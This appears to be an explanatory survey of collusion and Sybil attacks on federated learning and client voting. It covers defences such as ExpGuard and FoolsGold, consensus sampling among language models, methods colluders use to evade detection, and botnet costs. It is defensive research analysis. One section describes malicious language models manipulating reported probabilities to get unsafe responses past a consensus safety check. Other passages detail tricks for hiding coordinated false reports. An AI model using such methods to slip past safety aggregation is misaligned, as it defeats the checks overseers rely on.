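A server that receives predictions for many images over several rounds can also compare the clients' records. Roux and colleagues use this in a defence called ExpGuard. In every round, the server gives each client an outlier score $\sigma_i$, based on its predictions for the whole shared dataset, and updates the client's weight:

$$p_i^{t+1} = p_i^{t}\, e^{-\sigma_i} .$$

It then replaces the plain average with a weighted one. If the 11 honest clients score 0.2 in every round and the nine malicious ones score 1, the malicious clients' share of the weight falls from 45% at the start to 27% after one update, 7% after three and practically zero by the tenth.

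The most successful version bases each client's outlier score on how far its predictions lie along the direction in which the clients' predictions vary most. Colluders who all push the average the same way tend to create such a direction. An earlier defence, Cronus, applies the same idea to one image at a time and discards half of the predictions. Another alternative, the geometric median, is the list of probabilities with the smallest total distance to all the clients' predictions. The following table gives the accuracy on CINIC-10 when nine of the 20 clients are malicious.

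| Label chosen by the malicious clients | Mean | Geometric median | Cronus | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shared random label | 76.9% | 79.3% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| The class honest clients find least likely | 54.6% | 75.0% | 71.1% | 77.4% |
| The class least similar to the honest answer | 45.9% | 71.2% | 65.9% | 79.2% |

Against the most damaging attack, ExpGuard thus came within one percentage point of the accuracy without an attack. Under the same attack on CINIC-10, adding running weights to the other aggregation rules changed their accuracy by less than a point, leaving the mean at 45.8%, the geometric median at 71.9% and Cronus at 66.1%. These figures contradict Roux and colleagues' statement that running weights considerably improve every aggregation rule. Running weights worked only in combination with the direction of greatest variation, so how the server calculates outlier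 scores matters more than the memory of past rounds.

The defence was weaker against attackers who tried not to stand out. When the malicious clients kept their false predictions within the range of the honest ones, accuracy with ExpGuard on CIFAR-100 fell from 62.1% to 46.4%, compared with 66.8% when all clients were honest. The same predictions did less harm than the undisguised attacks when the server used a plain mean, which withstood them slightly better than ExpGuard did. An operator therefore can't choose the better rule without knowing whether the attacker expects a defence.

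These experiments favoured ExpGuard in some ways. All clients had data from the same distribution, so an honest client rarely looked unusual. The clients also kept their identities for all ten rounds, which the server needed in order to give them running weights. However, nine malicious clients out of 20 is the most an honest majority allows, and a smaller group would presumably do less damage. The CIFAR-100 figures deserve some caution because the researchers found no suitable public dataset and reused the clients' training images instead. They also repeated each experiment with only two random seeds.

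### Groups of generative models

Language models don't choose from a short list of classes, so a group of them can't simply count votes. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir proposed an alternative in 2025 called consensus sampling, which *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) tests and tries to improve. The method assumes $n$ models, of which $s$ are safe and fewer than $s$ are not. In each round, the system picks a model at random and lets it produce a response $y$. Every model $i$ reports the probability $p_i(y)$ that it would have given this response itself, and the system accepts the response with probability

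$$\sigma(y) = \frac{n}{s} \cdot \frac{p_{(1)}(y) + \dots + p_{(s)}(y)}{p_1(y) + \dots + p_n(y)} ,$$

where $p_{(1)}(y), \dots, p_{(s)}(y)$ are the $s$ lowest of the reported probabilities. If the system hasn't accepted a response after a fixed number of rounds, it abstains.

Suppose three of five models are safe. If only the two malicious models would give a dangerous response, the three lowest probabilities for that response are zero, so the system never accepts it. If all five models are equally likely to give a response, the system always accepts it. The method relies on agreement among the models, so it doesn't need a definition of a safe response.

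Malicious models can't get a response accepted on their own, but they can make good responses less likely to be accepted by reporting low probabilities for them. If three safe models would each give a response with probability 0.1 and two malicious models report zero, the chance of acceptance falls from 1 to 0.56. With 11 safe models out of 21, it falls to 0.17. Such reports lead to more abstentions and raise an unsafe response's chance of acceptance relative to a safe one's.

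*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* defines collusion as an attacker manipulating the probabilities of one or more malicious models to make the group more likely to deliver an unsafe response. A single manipulated model would meet this definition, although collusion otherwise involves at least two clients.

The proposed improvement, reliable consensus sampling, never abstains. If every round fails, the system takes the rejected responses with the highest $\sigma(y)$ and delivers the one whose $n-s$ highest reported probabilities have the largest sum.

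The researchers ran three small Qwen models on two collections of harmful requests and used the resulting probabilities for the safe models. They then altered these probabilities to simulate malicious models. The table gives averages over all group sizes and settings. The shares for malicious models follow by subtraction.

| Condition | Consensus sampling: safe model's response | Abstention | Malicious model's response | Reliable version: safe model's response | Malicious model's response |
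|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious minority | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Half of the models malicious | 15.8% | 72.5% | 11.7% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Collusion | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

The researchers report the "safe rate", the share of responses that came from safe models. Collusion reduced it from 20.4% to 1.5% for the original method and from 82.9% to 67.9% for the new one. But this measure counts an abstention as a failure, although the original method avoids harm by abstaining. Under collusion, the new method delivered a malicious model's response about twice as often as the original did. The original rarely answered under collusion, but when it did, nine out of ten responses came from a malicious model. The safe rate also doesn't show whether a response was harmful, and a malicious model may well produce a harmless one.

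The last step of the new method can even favour colluders. Suppose again that three of five models are safe and the system stops after three rounds. The safe models spread their probability evenly over the same ten good responses, and both malicious models put all of theirs on one bad response. The original method never delivers the bad response, but it abstains 30% of the time. In most of those cases, the bad response is among the rejected ones. Its two highest probabilities add up to 2, compared with 0.2 for a good response, so the new method selects it. By this calculation, the new method delivers the bad response 28% of the time.

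More rounds would solve the problem in this example, because the system would almost always accept a good response before running out. The theoretical guarantee in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* also assumes that the chance of all rounds failing is negligible.

A feedback step can improve the group over time. If a response later proves unsafe, the system identifies the model that gave it the highest probability and excludes that model from similar tasks. In the simulations with a malicious minority, about 90% of the models identified this way were malicious. The step works only if no model can deny or change the probabilities it reported earlier.

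### What the attackers knew

The attackers in these studies had very different amounts of information. In the tests with 17 clients, a malicious client that inverted its scores knew only its own prediction. The joint search used every honest report, the aggregation rule and the correct answer. Roux and colleagues let the malicious clients see all honest predictions but not the correct answers, which attackers hardly need when the honest clients are usually right. For the attack based on similarity, they also used a separate, fully trained model to identify similar classes. They concede that this is unrealistic and suggest that an attacker could instead use the server's model from an earlier round. In the experiments with generative models, the researchers derived the malicious probabilities from the safe models' probabilities, which a real attacker would have to know or guess.

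Knowing the group's uncorrupted result can help attackers more than adding another client. On CIFAR-10, three malicious clients that knew this result reduced the plain mean's accuracy to 49.7%, while four that relied on their own scores reduced it only to 59.8%. The same was true on the other two tasks. Keeping reports secret until all clients have sent theirs might therefore protect the vote more than keeping out a single malicious client. However, colluders could estimate the group's result by averaging their own models' scores, and Dhasade and colleagues didn't test how well that would work.

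None of these experiments involved a system in public use. Roux and colleagues mention a case that did: the artist Simon Weckert walked around Berlin with 99 smartphones and made Google Maps show a traffic jam and redirect cars. The phones presumably reported their true positions and speeds. The map was wrong because one pedestrian was counted as 99 drivers, so the attack used fake clients but did not need any of them to send a false report.

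## Why coordinated false reports are hard to detect

Coordination can hide false reports or expose them, depending on what the operator compares. Weckert's 99 phones moved through Berlin together, which 99 independent drivers would be unlikely to do, so a test for matching movements could have exposed them. But if one real driver had used the same street at normal speed, a test for unusual speeds might have rejected that driver's report, the only true one, because it differed most from the average.

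### Colluders move the average

The simplest test measures how far each report is from the group's average. Suppose four honest clients give class V the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and a lone liar reports 0.1. The average is 0.62. The liar is 0.52 away from it, and no honest client is more than 0.28 away, so the server discards the false report.

If three colluders report 0.1, the average of the seven reports falls to 0.47. The colluders are 0.37 away from it, but the honest client that reported 0.9 is 0.43 away, so the server discards that report. If it repeats the test on the remaining reports, it discards 0.8, then 0.7, then 0.6, and so expels all four honest clients.

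Many tests measure the distance in standard deviations. Suppose that all honest clients send the same report, while a share $\alpha$ of the group colludes on a false one at distance $d$. The average then lies $(1-\alpha)d$ from the colluders, and the standard deviation is $d\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$, so each colluder's distance in standard deviations is

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)d}{d\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}} .$$

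If the honest clients all agree and the colluders all send the same false report, the number of standard deviations between that report and the average depends only on the colluders' share of the group. One liar among 100 clients is 9.9 standard deviations from the average, but colluders who make up 10% of the group are only 3 away, and at 40% they are 1.2 away. A test that rejects reports more than three standard deviations from the average therefore never catches colluders who make up a tenth of the group, however extreme their report is. Disagreement among the honest clients makes the colluders even harder to detect.

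Measuring distance from the median solves the problem in the example with seven clients. The median is 0.6, the colluders are 0.5 away, and no honest client is more than 0.3 away. But if two more colluders join, the median drops to 0.1 and the honest clients become the outliers. *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2020) concludes that no summary statistic can protect a system that admits unlimited fake clients.

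They also tested Multi-Krum, which filters model updates without comparing them to a central value that attackers could shift. If the server expects $f$ of $n$ clients to be malicious, it adds up each update's distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours and discards the $f$ updates with the largest totals. With ten honest clients and nine fake ones, the rule counted eight neighbours, and each fake client had eight others trained on the same false data. The honest clients each held a different digit, so their updates differed widely, and the rule removed them instead of the fake ones.

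### Two explanations for the same reports

Suppose clients A, B, C, D and E answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A and B always give the same answer, and C, D and E always give the opposite one. A and B could be honest while the other three invert their answers, or C, D and E could be honest while A and B invert theirs. The reports fit both explanations equally well.

Occasional mistakes don't help to decide between them. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the probability that client $i$ reports the wrong answer, and assume that errors are independent and that yes and no are equally common. The probability of a set of reports $r_1, \dots, r_5$ is

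$$P(r) = \tfrac12 \prod_{i} P(r_i \mid \text{yes}) + \tfrac12 \prod_{i} P(r_i \mid \text{no}) .$$

Replacing every $\varepsilon_i$ with $1-\varepsilon_i$ swaps the two terms, so the sum is unchanged. Suppose A and B are wrong 10% of the time, and C, D and E invert answers that would have been right 90% of the time. The probability that A and B report yes while the others report no is $\tfrac12(0.9^5 + 0.1^5)$, or about 0.295. If C, D and E are honest and A and B invert their answers instead, it is $\tfrac12(0.1^5 + 0.9^5)$, which is the same. The two cases give equal probabilities for every pattern of reports, so asking more questions wouldn't help show which group is honest.

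An operator who assumes that most clients are honest must conclude that C, D and E are honest. If only A and B are honest, the operator accepts every inverted answer and records A and B as liars. Only information from outside the reports could correct this. For example, an operator who knows that 90% of heartbeats are normal can reject an explanation under which most are abnormal. With more than two classes, colluders can create the same ambiguity by always swapping the same two labels, such as N and V.

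Statisticians have long estimated how reliable observers are without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, did so for patient records. Their method estimates the true answers from the reports, then estimates each observer's error rates from those answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. If it starts from the majority's answers, its final estimates will normally agree with them, so it still relies on the assumption that the majority is right.

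Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, studied paid crowd workers who may collude on two-class questions. Two workers with independent errors agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$1 - \varepsilon_j - \varepsilon_k + 2\varepsilon_j\varepsilon_k .$$

An operator can measure how often each pair of workers agrees and solve the resulting equations for the workers' error rates. If every pair always agrees, either all workers are perfect or all are always wrong. To get a single solution, the operator only needs to assume that workers are right more than half the time on average and that at least three of them do something other than guess.

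But the equations also assume that a worker's chance of error is the same for every question. Colluders who lie only on chosen questions violate this assumption, and because their errors coincide, they agree more often than the formula predicts. Kleindessner and Awasthi prove that two halves of a group can then be impossible to tell apart by their agreement rates. Suppose members of the same half agree on 82% of questions and members of different halves agree on 66%. One half could be honest clients that each err independently on 10% of questions, and the other could be colluders that each err on 30%, often on the same ones. The agreement rates would be the same if the two halves swapped roles. Every client is right more than half the time in both cases, so that assumption no longer shows which half is honest.

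Their algorithm therefore needs at least $n/2 + 2$ workers who err independently, each with a probability that is below one half and the same for every question. That allows 48 colluders among 100 clients and six among 17, but none among five, so the guarantee would not protect a consortium of five hospitals from collusion.

### Lies within the range of honest disagreement

Hospitals with different patients train different models, which often disagree about the same signal. Colluders can use this by exaggerating only as much as an honest client might. Let $m$ be the true class's average lead over the attacker's target among the honest clients, and $s$ the standard deviation of that lead from client to client. If a share $\alpha$ of the group colludes and reports a lead of $m - zs$, staying within $z$ standard deviations of the honest average, the lead for the whole group is

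$$(1-\alpha)m + \alpha(m - zs) = m - \alpha z s .$$

The target wins only if $m < \alpha z s$. Suppose that 20% of the clients collude ($\alpha = 0.2$) and stay within two standard deviations ($z = 2$). They can then overturn leads below 0.12 if honest clients have a standard deviation of 0.3, but only leads below 0.02 if it is 0.05. Without the need to hide, they could overturn leads of up to 0.25, so hiding reduces the largest lead they can overturn by about half when honest clients are diverse and by about 90% when they are uniform.

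The 2019 attack *A Little Is Enough* applied this idea to model parameters. The colluders estimated how much honest updates vary and shifted the parameters by an amount within that variation. When Mouri and colleagues later tested the attack with 20% malicious clients, it was ineffective in most cases where the server used a defence. Similar disguises can still work in distillation, where false predictions within the honest range did considerable harm to ExpGuard.

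If clients report only labels, their reports have no size for colluders to adjust, and colluders hardly need to disguise their false reports. A false V is not unusual if even one honest monitor also reports V, as happened with the first heart signal.

### Lies on a few questions

An operator who later learns the right answers can check each client's record and catch one that lies all the time. Suppose an honest client is right on 90% of questions. Over 1,000 questions, it will be right about 900 times, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}$, or 9.5. A client that lies on five of those questions loses about 4.5 right answers, which is half a standard deviation. It could lie on 21 and still be within two standard deviations of the honest average. Over 100,000 questions, it could lie on 210. A longer record therefore leaves room for more lies, though they make up a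 smaller share of the answers, and an attacker needs only one lie to make a dangerous heartbeat pass as normal.

In *Robust and Resilient Federated Learning for Securing Future Networks*, Siriwardhana, Porambage and colleagues used the same principle to attack a model that reads handwritten digits. Their malicious clients labelled images of 1 as 7 and left all other labels alone, so that the model would behave normally on the other digits. When the attack succeeded, the model no longer recognised any 1s and became worse at recognising 7s, while its accuracy on the other digits stayed about the same.

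### Reports the server cannot read

Some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the clients' reports, so the server cannot inspect individual ones. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its report and the other subtracts. Each report then looks random, but the random numbers cancel when the server adds the reports together.

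With secure aggregation, a server may learn that N received 60 votes and V received 40, but not which clients voted for V. It therefore can't compare a client with the group, with its own past or with other clients, so Fung and colleagues had to assume that clients don't use secure aggregation. This obstacle comes from a decision to protect privacy rather than from collusion itself, and it doesn't affect the five heart monitors, which broadcast their reports openly.

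### Similarity as evidence

Colluders have to push the result in the same direction, which may make them resemble each other. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, use correlations among workers' answers to identify large numbers of adversaries, including those who cooperate. Fung and colleagues built a defence for federated learning, FoolsGold, on a similar idea. It measures the cosine similarity between two updates $a$ and $b$,

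$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert} ,$$

which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and $-1$ if they are opposite. The server proceeds as follows.

1. It adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far, because random variation in training can hide the resemblance between colluders in a single round.
2. It compares these sums for every pair of clients, with more weight on the parameters that matter most for the model's predictions.
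3. If a client resembles a more suspicious one, the server reduces the similarity it counts against the less suspicious client. This protects honest clients that happen to resemble a colluder.
4. It gives each client a weight of 1 minus its highest remaining similarity, rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, and pushes weights near zero down to zero.

The last adjustment matters because small weights add up. If 990 fake clients with a similarity of 0.98 each keep a weight of 0.02, their total weight is 19.8, which is more than ten honest clients can have. With the adjustment, FoolsGold stopped 990 fake clients from taking over a model that ten honest clients were training. Adding clones makes the test more reliable, but makes an average or a median less reliable. FoolsGold worked worst against a single attacker, which has no accomplice to resemble, and in one such test it wrongly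 penalised an honest client.

Colluders who know that a test looks for similar updates can evade it. Suppose two of them want to send the update (1, 0), and only the first number matters for the attack. If one sends (1, 3) and the other (1, −3), their similarity falls from 1 to −0.8, but their sum is still (2, 0). This trick defeated FoolsGold when FoolsGold compared all parameters equally, but failed when it compared only the most important 10% or less. But if the comparison used too few parameters, honest clients began to look like colluders.

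Fung and colleagues also describe colluders who calculate how similar their updates are to each other and send a false update only when the similarity is low enough. If they can do so in only a quarter of the rounds, they need four fake clients to match the influence of one honest client. An attacker with enough clients can still win, but it must guess how many it needs because it doesn't know the honest clients' data.

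Siriwardhana and colleagues controlled 12 of 40 clients and arranged them in groups of four that added opposite or perpendicular noise to unimportant parameters. With enough noise, the attackers resembled each other less than the honest clients did, so FoolsGold reduced the honest clients' influence. But the noise also made the false updates unusually large. The researchers stopped the attack in every trial by sorting clients into two groups by update size and rejecting the group with the larger updates, provided that they set a low enough threshold for treating the groups as distinct.

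In a vote, colluders who submit full reports can similarly vary the scores of classes that have no chance of winning. If they submit only labels, they have nothing to vary, because the attack requires them all to name the same class.

### When colluders outnumber honest clients

A server that relies on similarity does not necessarily need an honest majority. In *Securing Federated Learning against Overwhelming Collusive Attackers* (2022), Ranjan, Gupta and colleagues tested two ways of finding groups of colluders among 50 clients. The first computes the correlation between every pair of updates and links the clients into a tree, adding the strongest correlations first and skipping any link that would close a loop. It then cuts the weakest link and excludes the part with the higher average correlation. The second isolates the most similar clients by removing clients one at a time and keeping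 each removal that makes the remaining group more tightly correlated.

The attackers swapped the labels 0 and 1 in a set of handwritten digits, or "T-shirt" and "trouser" in a set of clothing images. The table shows how often the finished model misclassified the targeted images when 70% of the clients were attackers.

| Method | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of correlations | 0% | 1% |
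| Densest group | 0% | 0.57% |
| FoolsGold | 100% | 76.3% |
| Plain average, no defence | 96.4% | 71.7% |

FoolsGold did worse here than no defence, although Fung and colleagues had found it effective against 99% fake clients. Ranjan and colleagues explain that it mistakenly excluded honest clients. In the test with 990 fake clients, each honest client held only one digit, so honest updates were easy to distinguish from each other. Honest clients in the 2022 experiments had overlapping data, so their updates were probably more alike.

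Instead of assuming an honest majority, the two new methods assume that any two attackers are more alike than any two honest clients, and that any two honest clients are more alike than an attacker and an honest client. Ranjan and colleagues observed roughly this pattern, but only for attackers who trained on swapped labels and made no attempt to hide. Noise like that of Siriwardhana and colleagues could reverse the pattern. As described, the tree method always cuts a link and excludes one of the resulting parts, so it would remove honest clients even from a group with no attackers.

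These results don't settle the disagreement among clients A to E either. C, D and E are perfectly correlated, as are A and B, so similarity gives no reason to suspect one group more than the other. The two new methods also needed between 2 and 29 rounds to identify every attacker, while a vote on one question has only one round.

### How much a shared mistake reveals

Votes over many questions can provide evidence of coordination. Two honest clients should often agree on the right answer, since there is only one. If two clients keep giving the same wrong answers, one may be copying the other, or someone may be directing both. The problem also arises when websites merge data from sources that contradict each other. *Integrating Conflicting Data*, by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, examines the role of dependence between such sources.

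Suppose that each client is wrong on 20% of questions and that errors fall evenly on the $K-1$ wrong classes. Client 1 has given a particular wrong answer. If client 2 copies client 1, it gives the same answer with probability 1. If client 2 works independently, it does so with probability $0.2/(K-1)$. A shared error therefore favours copying by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.2/(K-1)} = \frac{K-1}{0.2} .$$

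A shared right answer favours copying only by $1/0.8$, or 1.25.

| Classes | Factor for one shared error | Shared errors needed for a factor above one million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 45 | 4 |
| 100 | 495 | 3 |

Operators need such large factors because they compare many pairs of clients. A system of 1,000 clients has 499,500 pairs, so some will share a few errors by chance.

The table assumes that client 2 copies every answer. Colluders who lie together on only a few questions are harder to find. With ten classes and 1,000 questions, two independent clients share about 4.4 errors by chance. Two colluders who also tell the same lie on five questions share about nine. But 17 honest clients form 136 pairs, and about five of those pairs will also share nine or more errors.

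Larger groups of colluders can be detected after fewer questions. The chance that four particular honest clients all give the same wrong answer to a question is about two in a million. Over 1,000 questions, this will happen about five times among all possible groups of four from the 17, but it is practically impossible for it to happen five times with the same four.

However, the test requires the operator to know that the answer was wrong. If a lie wins the vote and the operator accepts it as true, the colluders appear to have agreed on the right answer, which is hardly evidence of copying. The honest clients that voted for the true class appear to have shared a mistake, so they become the suspects. Until the operator learns the true class, the test works best against lies that lost the vote.

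### Honest models that make the same mistakes

The factors in the table are too high if honest models tend to make the same mistakes. Let $g$ be the probability that a second honest model errs where the first has erred, and $a$ the probability that it then gives the same wrong answer. The factor becomes

$$\frac{1}{g\,a} .$$

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured $a$ for language models on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs of models gave the same answer to 42% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 13% expected from random errors. On another leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, the rate was 60% instead of the expected 33%. If $g$ is still 0.2, the first result reduces the factor for a shared error from 39 to 12.

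Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and differed in design. Two models from different companies gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An operator who found such a pair among its clients couldn't tell from the answers whether one had copied the other or both had learned the same mistakes.

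More recent measurements are higher still. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. If a second model errs on half of the questions the first gets wrong, the factor falls to $1/(0.5 \times 0.87)$, or 2.3, regardless of the number of options. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%, so shared errors made the vote less accurate even without an attacker. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters.

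These language models were developed separately, and none of the studies examined federated clients. But clients that start from the same jointly trained model should be even more likely to share mistakes. Shared mistakes also undermine Kleindessner and Awasthi's guarantee, which depends on reliable workers making independent errors. Colluders benefit by choosing a wrong answer that honest models often give, because their agreement then looks like an ordinary shared mistake.

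### Malicious clients that never communicate

Colluders who exchange messages during an attack create network traffic that a firewall might detect. XFED, an attack by Mouri and colleagues, avoids this traffic. Each infected device computes an honest update from its own data, then adds a step in the opposite direction. It bases the size of the step on how much the shared model has changed from round to round, because these changes eventually become about as large as the differences among honest clients. So the false updates vary from device to device, as honest ones do.

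Mouri and colleagues' tests of the FoolsGold defence indicate how much this helps. They trained a model to read handwritten digits with 20% malicious clients. XFED reduced accuracy by 36 percentage points, while three attacks in which colluders send identical or nearly identical updates reduced it by less than 5 points each, even though those attackers knew more than XFED's. The advantage was not consistent, since XFED reduced accuracy by about 10 points or less in five of the eight settings they tested with FoolsGold. The only defence that reliably withstood XFED gave the server trusted data of its own.

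The closest equivalent in a vote is a malicious client that reports the wrong class its own model scores highest. Such clients don't need to communicate, and their false labels are the same mistakes an honest client with an inaccurate model would make. But they may split their votes among different wrong classes, as in the tests with 17 clients.

### When coordination exposes the attacker

Coordinating on a single question helps the attacker and adds almost no risk of detection, because the operator has no earlier answers to check for a pattern. If honest clients also disagree with each other, the false labels can look like ordinary disagreement.

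The risk of detection grows with every question on which the same clients give the same false answer and the operator later learns the truth. It grows faster when there are many classes and when honest models make different mistakes. In a two-class vote among similar models, even a long record may not be enough to expose collusion, because honest clients will often make the same mistakes as each other.

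An attacker with spare clients can reduce the risk of detection by rotating which ones cast false votes. Suppose it controls 20 clients, needs only four false votes per question and chooses four clients at random each time. Any particular pair then casts false votes together in about three of every 100 attacks, compared with all 100 if the attacker used the same four clients every time. A botnet of phones may have enough clients to rotate, but an attacker who has broken into two of five hospitals has to use the same two every time.

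## What it costs to control enough clients

The claim of 2022 was that compromising a majority is too expensive to be practical. The simplest way to test it is to multiply the number of clients the attacker needs, $k$, by the price of controlling one, $c$:

$$\text{cost} = k \times c .$$

The number of clients an attacker needs and the price of each depend on whether the clients are fake or compromised. If the honest clients all vote the same way, the attacker needs about twice as many fake clients as compromised ones. Fake clients are therefore cheaper overall if each costs less than half as much as a compromised one, and they usually cost far less than that.

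The formula also assumes that enough clients are for sale and that they all cost the same, but often neither is true.

### A price list for hijacked devices

Mozaffari and colleagues estimate the cost of attacking an application that runs on traffic cameras or home routers. Many such devices already belong to botnets, networks of infected machines controlled by one operator. The researchers assume that an attacker can buy control of a hijacked device for $1 and that one device in 100 runs the target application. Botnet operators generally don't know which applications their devices run, so a buyer who wants $m$ compromised clients has to buy $100m$ devices. A compromised client therefore costs $100. A fake client costs $1, because the attacker can install the application on any hijacked device.

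A hybrid attack with $m$ malicious clients, of which $m'$ are genuine, costs $\max(100m', m)$ dollars. To get three compromised clients and 247 fake ones, the attacker buys 300 devices for 300 dollars, expects three of them to run the application already, and installs it on 247 others.

Mozaffari and colleagues tested these attacks on 1,000 clients that jointly trained a model on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The server chose 25 clients at random in each round and took the median of their values for each parameter. Without an attack, the model reached 76.1% accuracy. The table shows the results when 20% of the clients were malicious.

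| Malicious clients | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.8% |
| 1 compromised, 249 fake | $250 | 13.3% |
| 3 compromised, 247 fake | $300 | 11.7% |
| 200 compromised | $20,000 | 10.6% |

Guessing among ten classes would give 10% accuracy, so the $300 attack ruined the model about as thoroughly as the $20,000 one. Their results differed by much less than repeated runs of the hybrid attack did, which varied by about six percentage points.

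Compromised clients are useful in this experiment because they hold real images, which the attacker needs to generate synthetic ones for the fake clients. In a test with 10% malicious clients, five of them compromised, accuracy fell to 33.5% with synthetic images but only to 65.1% when the attacker reused the original images unchanged. Fake clients with no real data were also much weaker in some settings. When they made up 10% of the group, they lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points on a server that used Multi-Krum.

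A fake client needs no images or heart signals to report V, and the server counts its label like any other. An attacker who wants to control a vote therefore has little reason to compromise even three real clients, unless the system keeps fake ones out.

The $20,000 price also depends on that condition. To get 200 compromised clients, the attacker buys 20,000 devices and discards the other 19,800. If the system admitted fake clients, the attacker could install the application on those devices too and outnumber the 1,000 original clients. Paying $100 per client makes sense only if something stops the other 99 devices from joining.

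### The price of a vote among 1,000 clients

The next table applies the same prices to a single vote, assuming the attacker compromises clients at random, as a buyer of hijacked devices would.

| How the 1,000 clients would vote without an attack | Compromised clients needed | Cost | Fake clients needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All for the same class | 501 | $50,100 | 1,001 | $1,001 |
| 80% for the right class, 20% for the attacker's | about 375 | $37,500 | about 600 | $600 |
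| 55% for the leading class, 35% for the attacker's, 10% for a third | about 167 | $16,700 | 201 | $201 |

Whether $50,100 is expensive depends on what the attacker gains. According to Tom's Hardware's *DoJ dismantles botnet made of 360,000 infected routers and IOT devices*, the US Justice Department linked a botnet called SocksEscort to crimes that included a $1 million loss for one cryptocurrency customer. An attacker who expected to gain that much from a false answer could easily afford a majority at these prices. Reusing the same 501 compromised clients for 1,000 questions would reduce the cost to about $50 per question, but it would also give the operator more evidence of collusion.

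The supply of devices is a more serious obstacle. If one device in 100 runs the application, the attacker has to buy 50,100 devices to find 501 clients. But if the application has only 1,000 clients, there are only 100,000 devices of that kind. The attacker would have to control half of them, and there may be no botnet operator with that many to sell. To control a given share of the clients, an attacker who buys devices at random needs about the same share of all such devices, so $50,100 is probably too low an estimate for compromised clients. This limit doesn't apply to fake clients, because the attacker can run them on any device.

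### Why one machine can pass as many clients

Even $1 may be too high an estimate of the cost of a fake client, because it assumes that each one needs a separate device. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) how hard it is to enforce that requirement in a network whose members don't know each other. A client can identify itself with a cryptographic key that nobody else can forge, but a single machine can generate any number of keys.

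Without outside help, the network can only test whether two identities belong to different machines by giving them tasks that one machine couldn't complete for both. It might require a quick reply, storage of a large amount of data, or the solution to a computational puzzle. But the weakest honest client also has to pass, so an attacker's machine with $\rho$ times that client's resources can pass as $\rho$ clients. If the weakest client is a doorbell camera and a server computes 1,000 times as fast, two such servers could supply the 1,001 fake clients in the table.

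All identities must also take the test at the same time. Otherwise, one machine can solve puzzles one after another, each under a new name, without limit. A storage test is a partial exception because the network can keep requesting pieces of the stored data, but the test then occupies most of each client's storage.

The network could instead let existing clients vouch for new ones. If it admits anyone with 50 vouchers, 50 malicious clients can vouch for as many fake ones as they like. A single weak machine can also gain extra identities if the honest clients don't coordinate when they test newcomers. With 1,000 honest clients, it can present a different identity to each of 20 groups of 50, one group after another, and get all 20 identities admitted. If every malicious machine does this, a system that can tolerate up to half of its identities being malicious can tolerate only about 2.5% of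 its machines being malicious.

Douceur concludes that a large network needs a trusted authority to give each participant one identity. The authority may be implicit. A system that identifies clients by internet address relies on the organisations that allocate addresses, and one that uses keys built into hardware relies on whoever issued the keys.

An authority still needs a way to tell whether two applicants are different. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that this usually takes a manual or in-person check, which can be costly and slow in a large system. The authority must also find and revoke stolen identities. The price of a fake client therefore depends largely on how much the operator spends on checking identities.

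### A service with a billion phones

Large services do make such checks, and for them the 2022 claim is much more convincing. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that research on poisoning assumes far more malicious clients than any real attacker could obtain. Gboard has about a billion installations, so published attacks that need 25% of the clients would take 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% (1 million phones) a realistic upper limit for attackers who only alter the data on the phones, and 0.01% (100,000 phones) for those who break into the phones and change what they send.

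An attacker normally has to control what a client sends to cast a false vote, so 0.01% is the closer comparison. These limits come from surveys and discussions with experts, not from a count of compromised phones. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google.

The limits reflect more than the price of devices. An attacker can buy phones for about $25 each and remove their built-in restrictions, pay for access to an existing botnet, or find a flaw in a popular app. It then has to evade malware scanners and Android's own checks, and it needs skilled engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that the same engineers could use their access to steal passwords, commit bank fraud or demand ransoms.

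In a vote among all billion phones, buying enough new phones to outvote unanimous honest ones would be prohibitively expensive, at more than $25 billion. Using small committees doesn't help the attacker much. If 0.1% of the phones are malicious, a random committee of five has a malicious majority about once in 100 million draws.

The same share of compromised clients can do more harm in training than in a vote. When 0.01% of the clients sent poisoned updates to a server that used a plain average, a handwriting model's accuracy fell from 83.4% to 73.4%. In a vote, compromising 0.01% of the clients reverses the result only if the lead is less than 0.02% of the votes.

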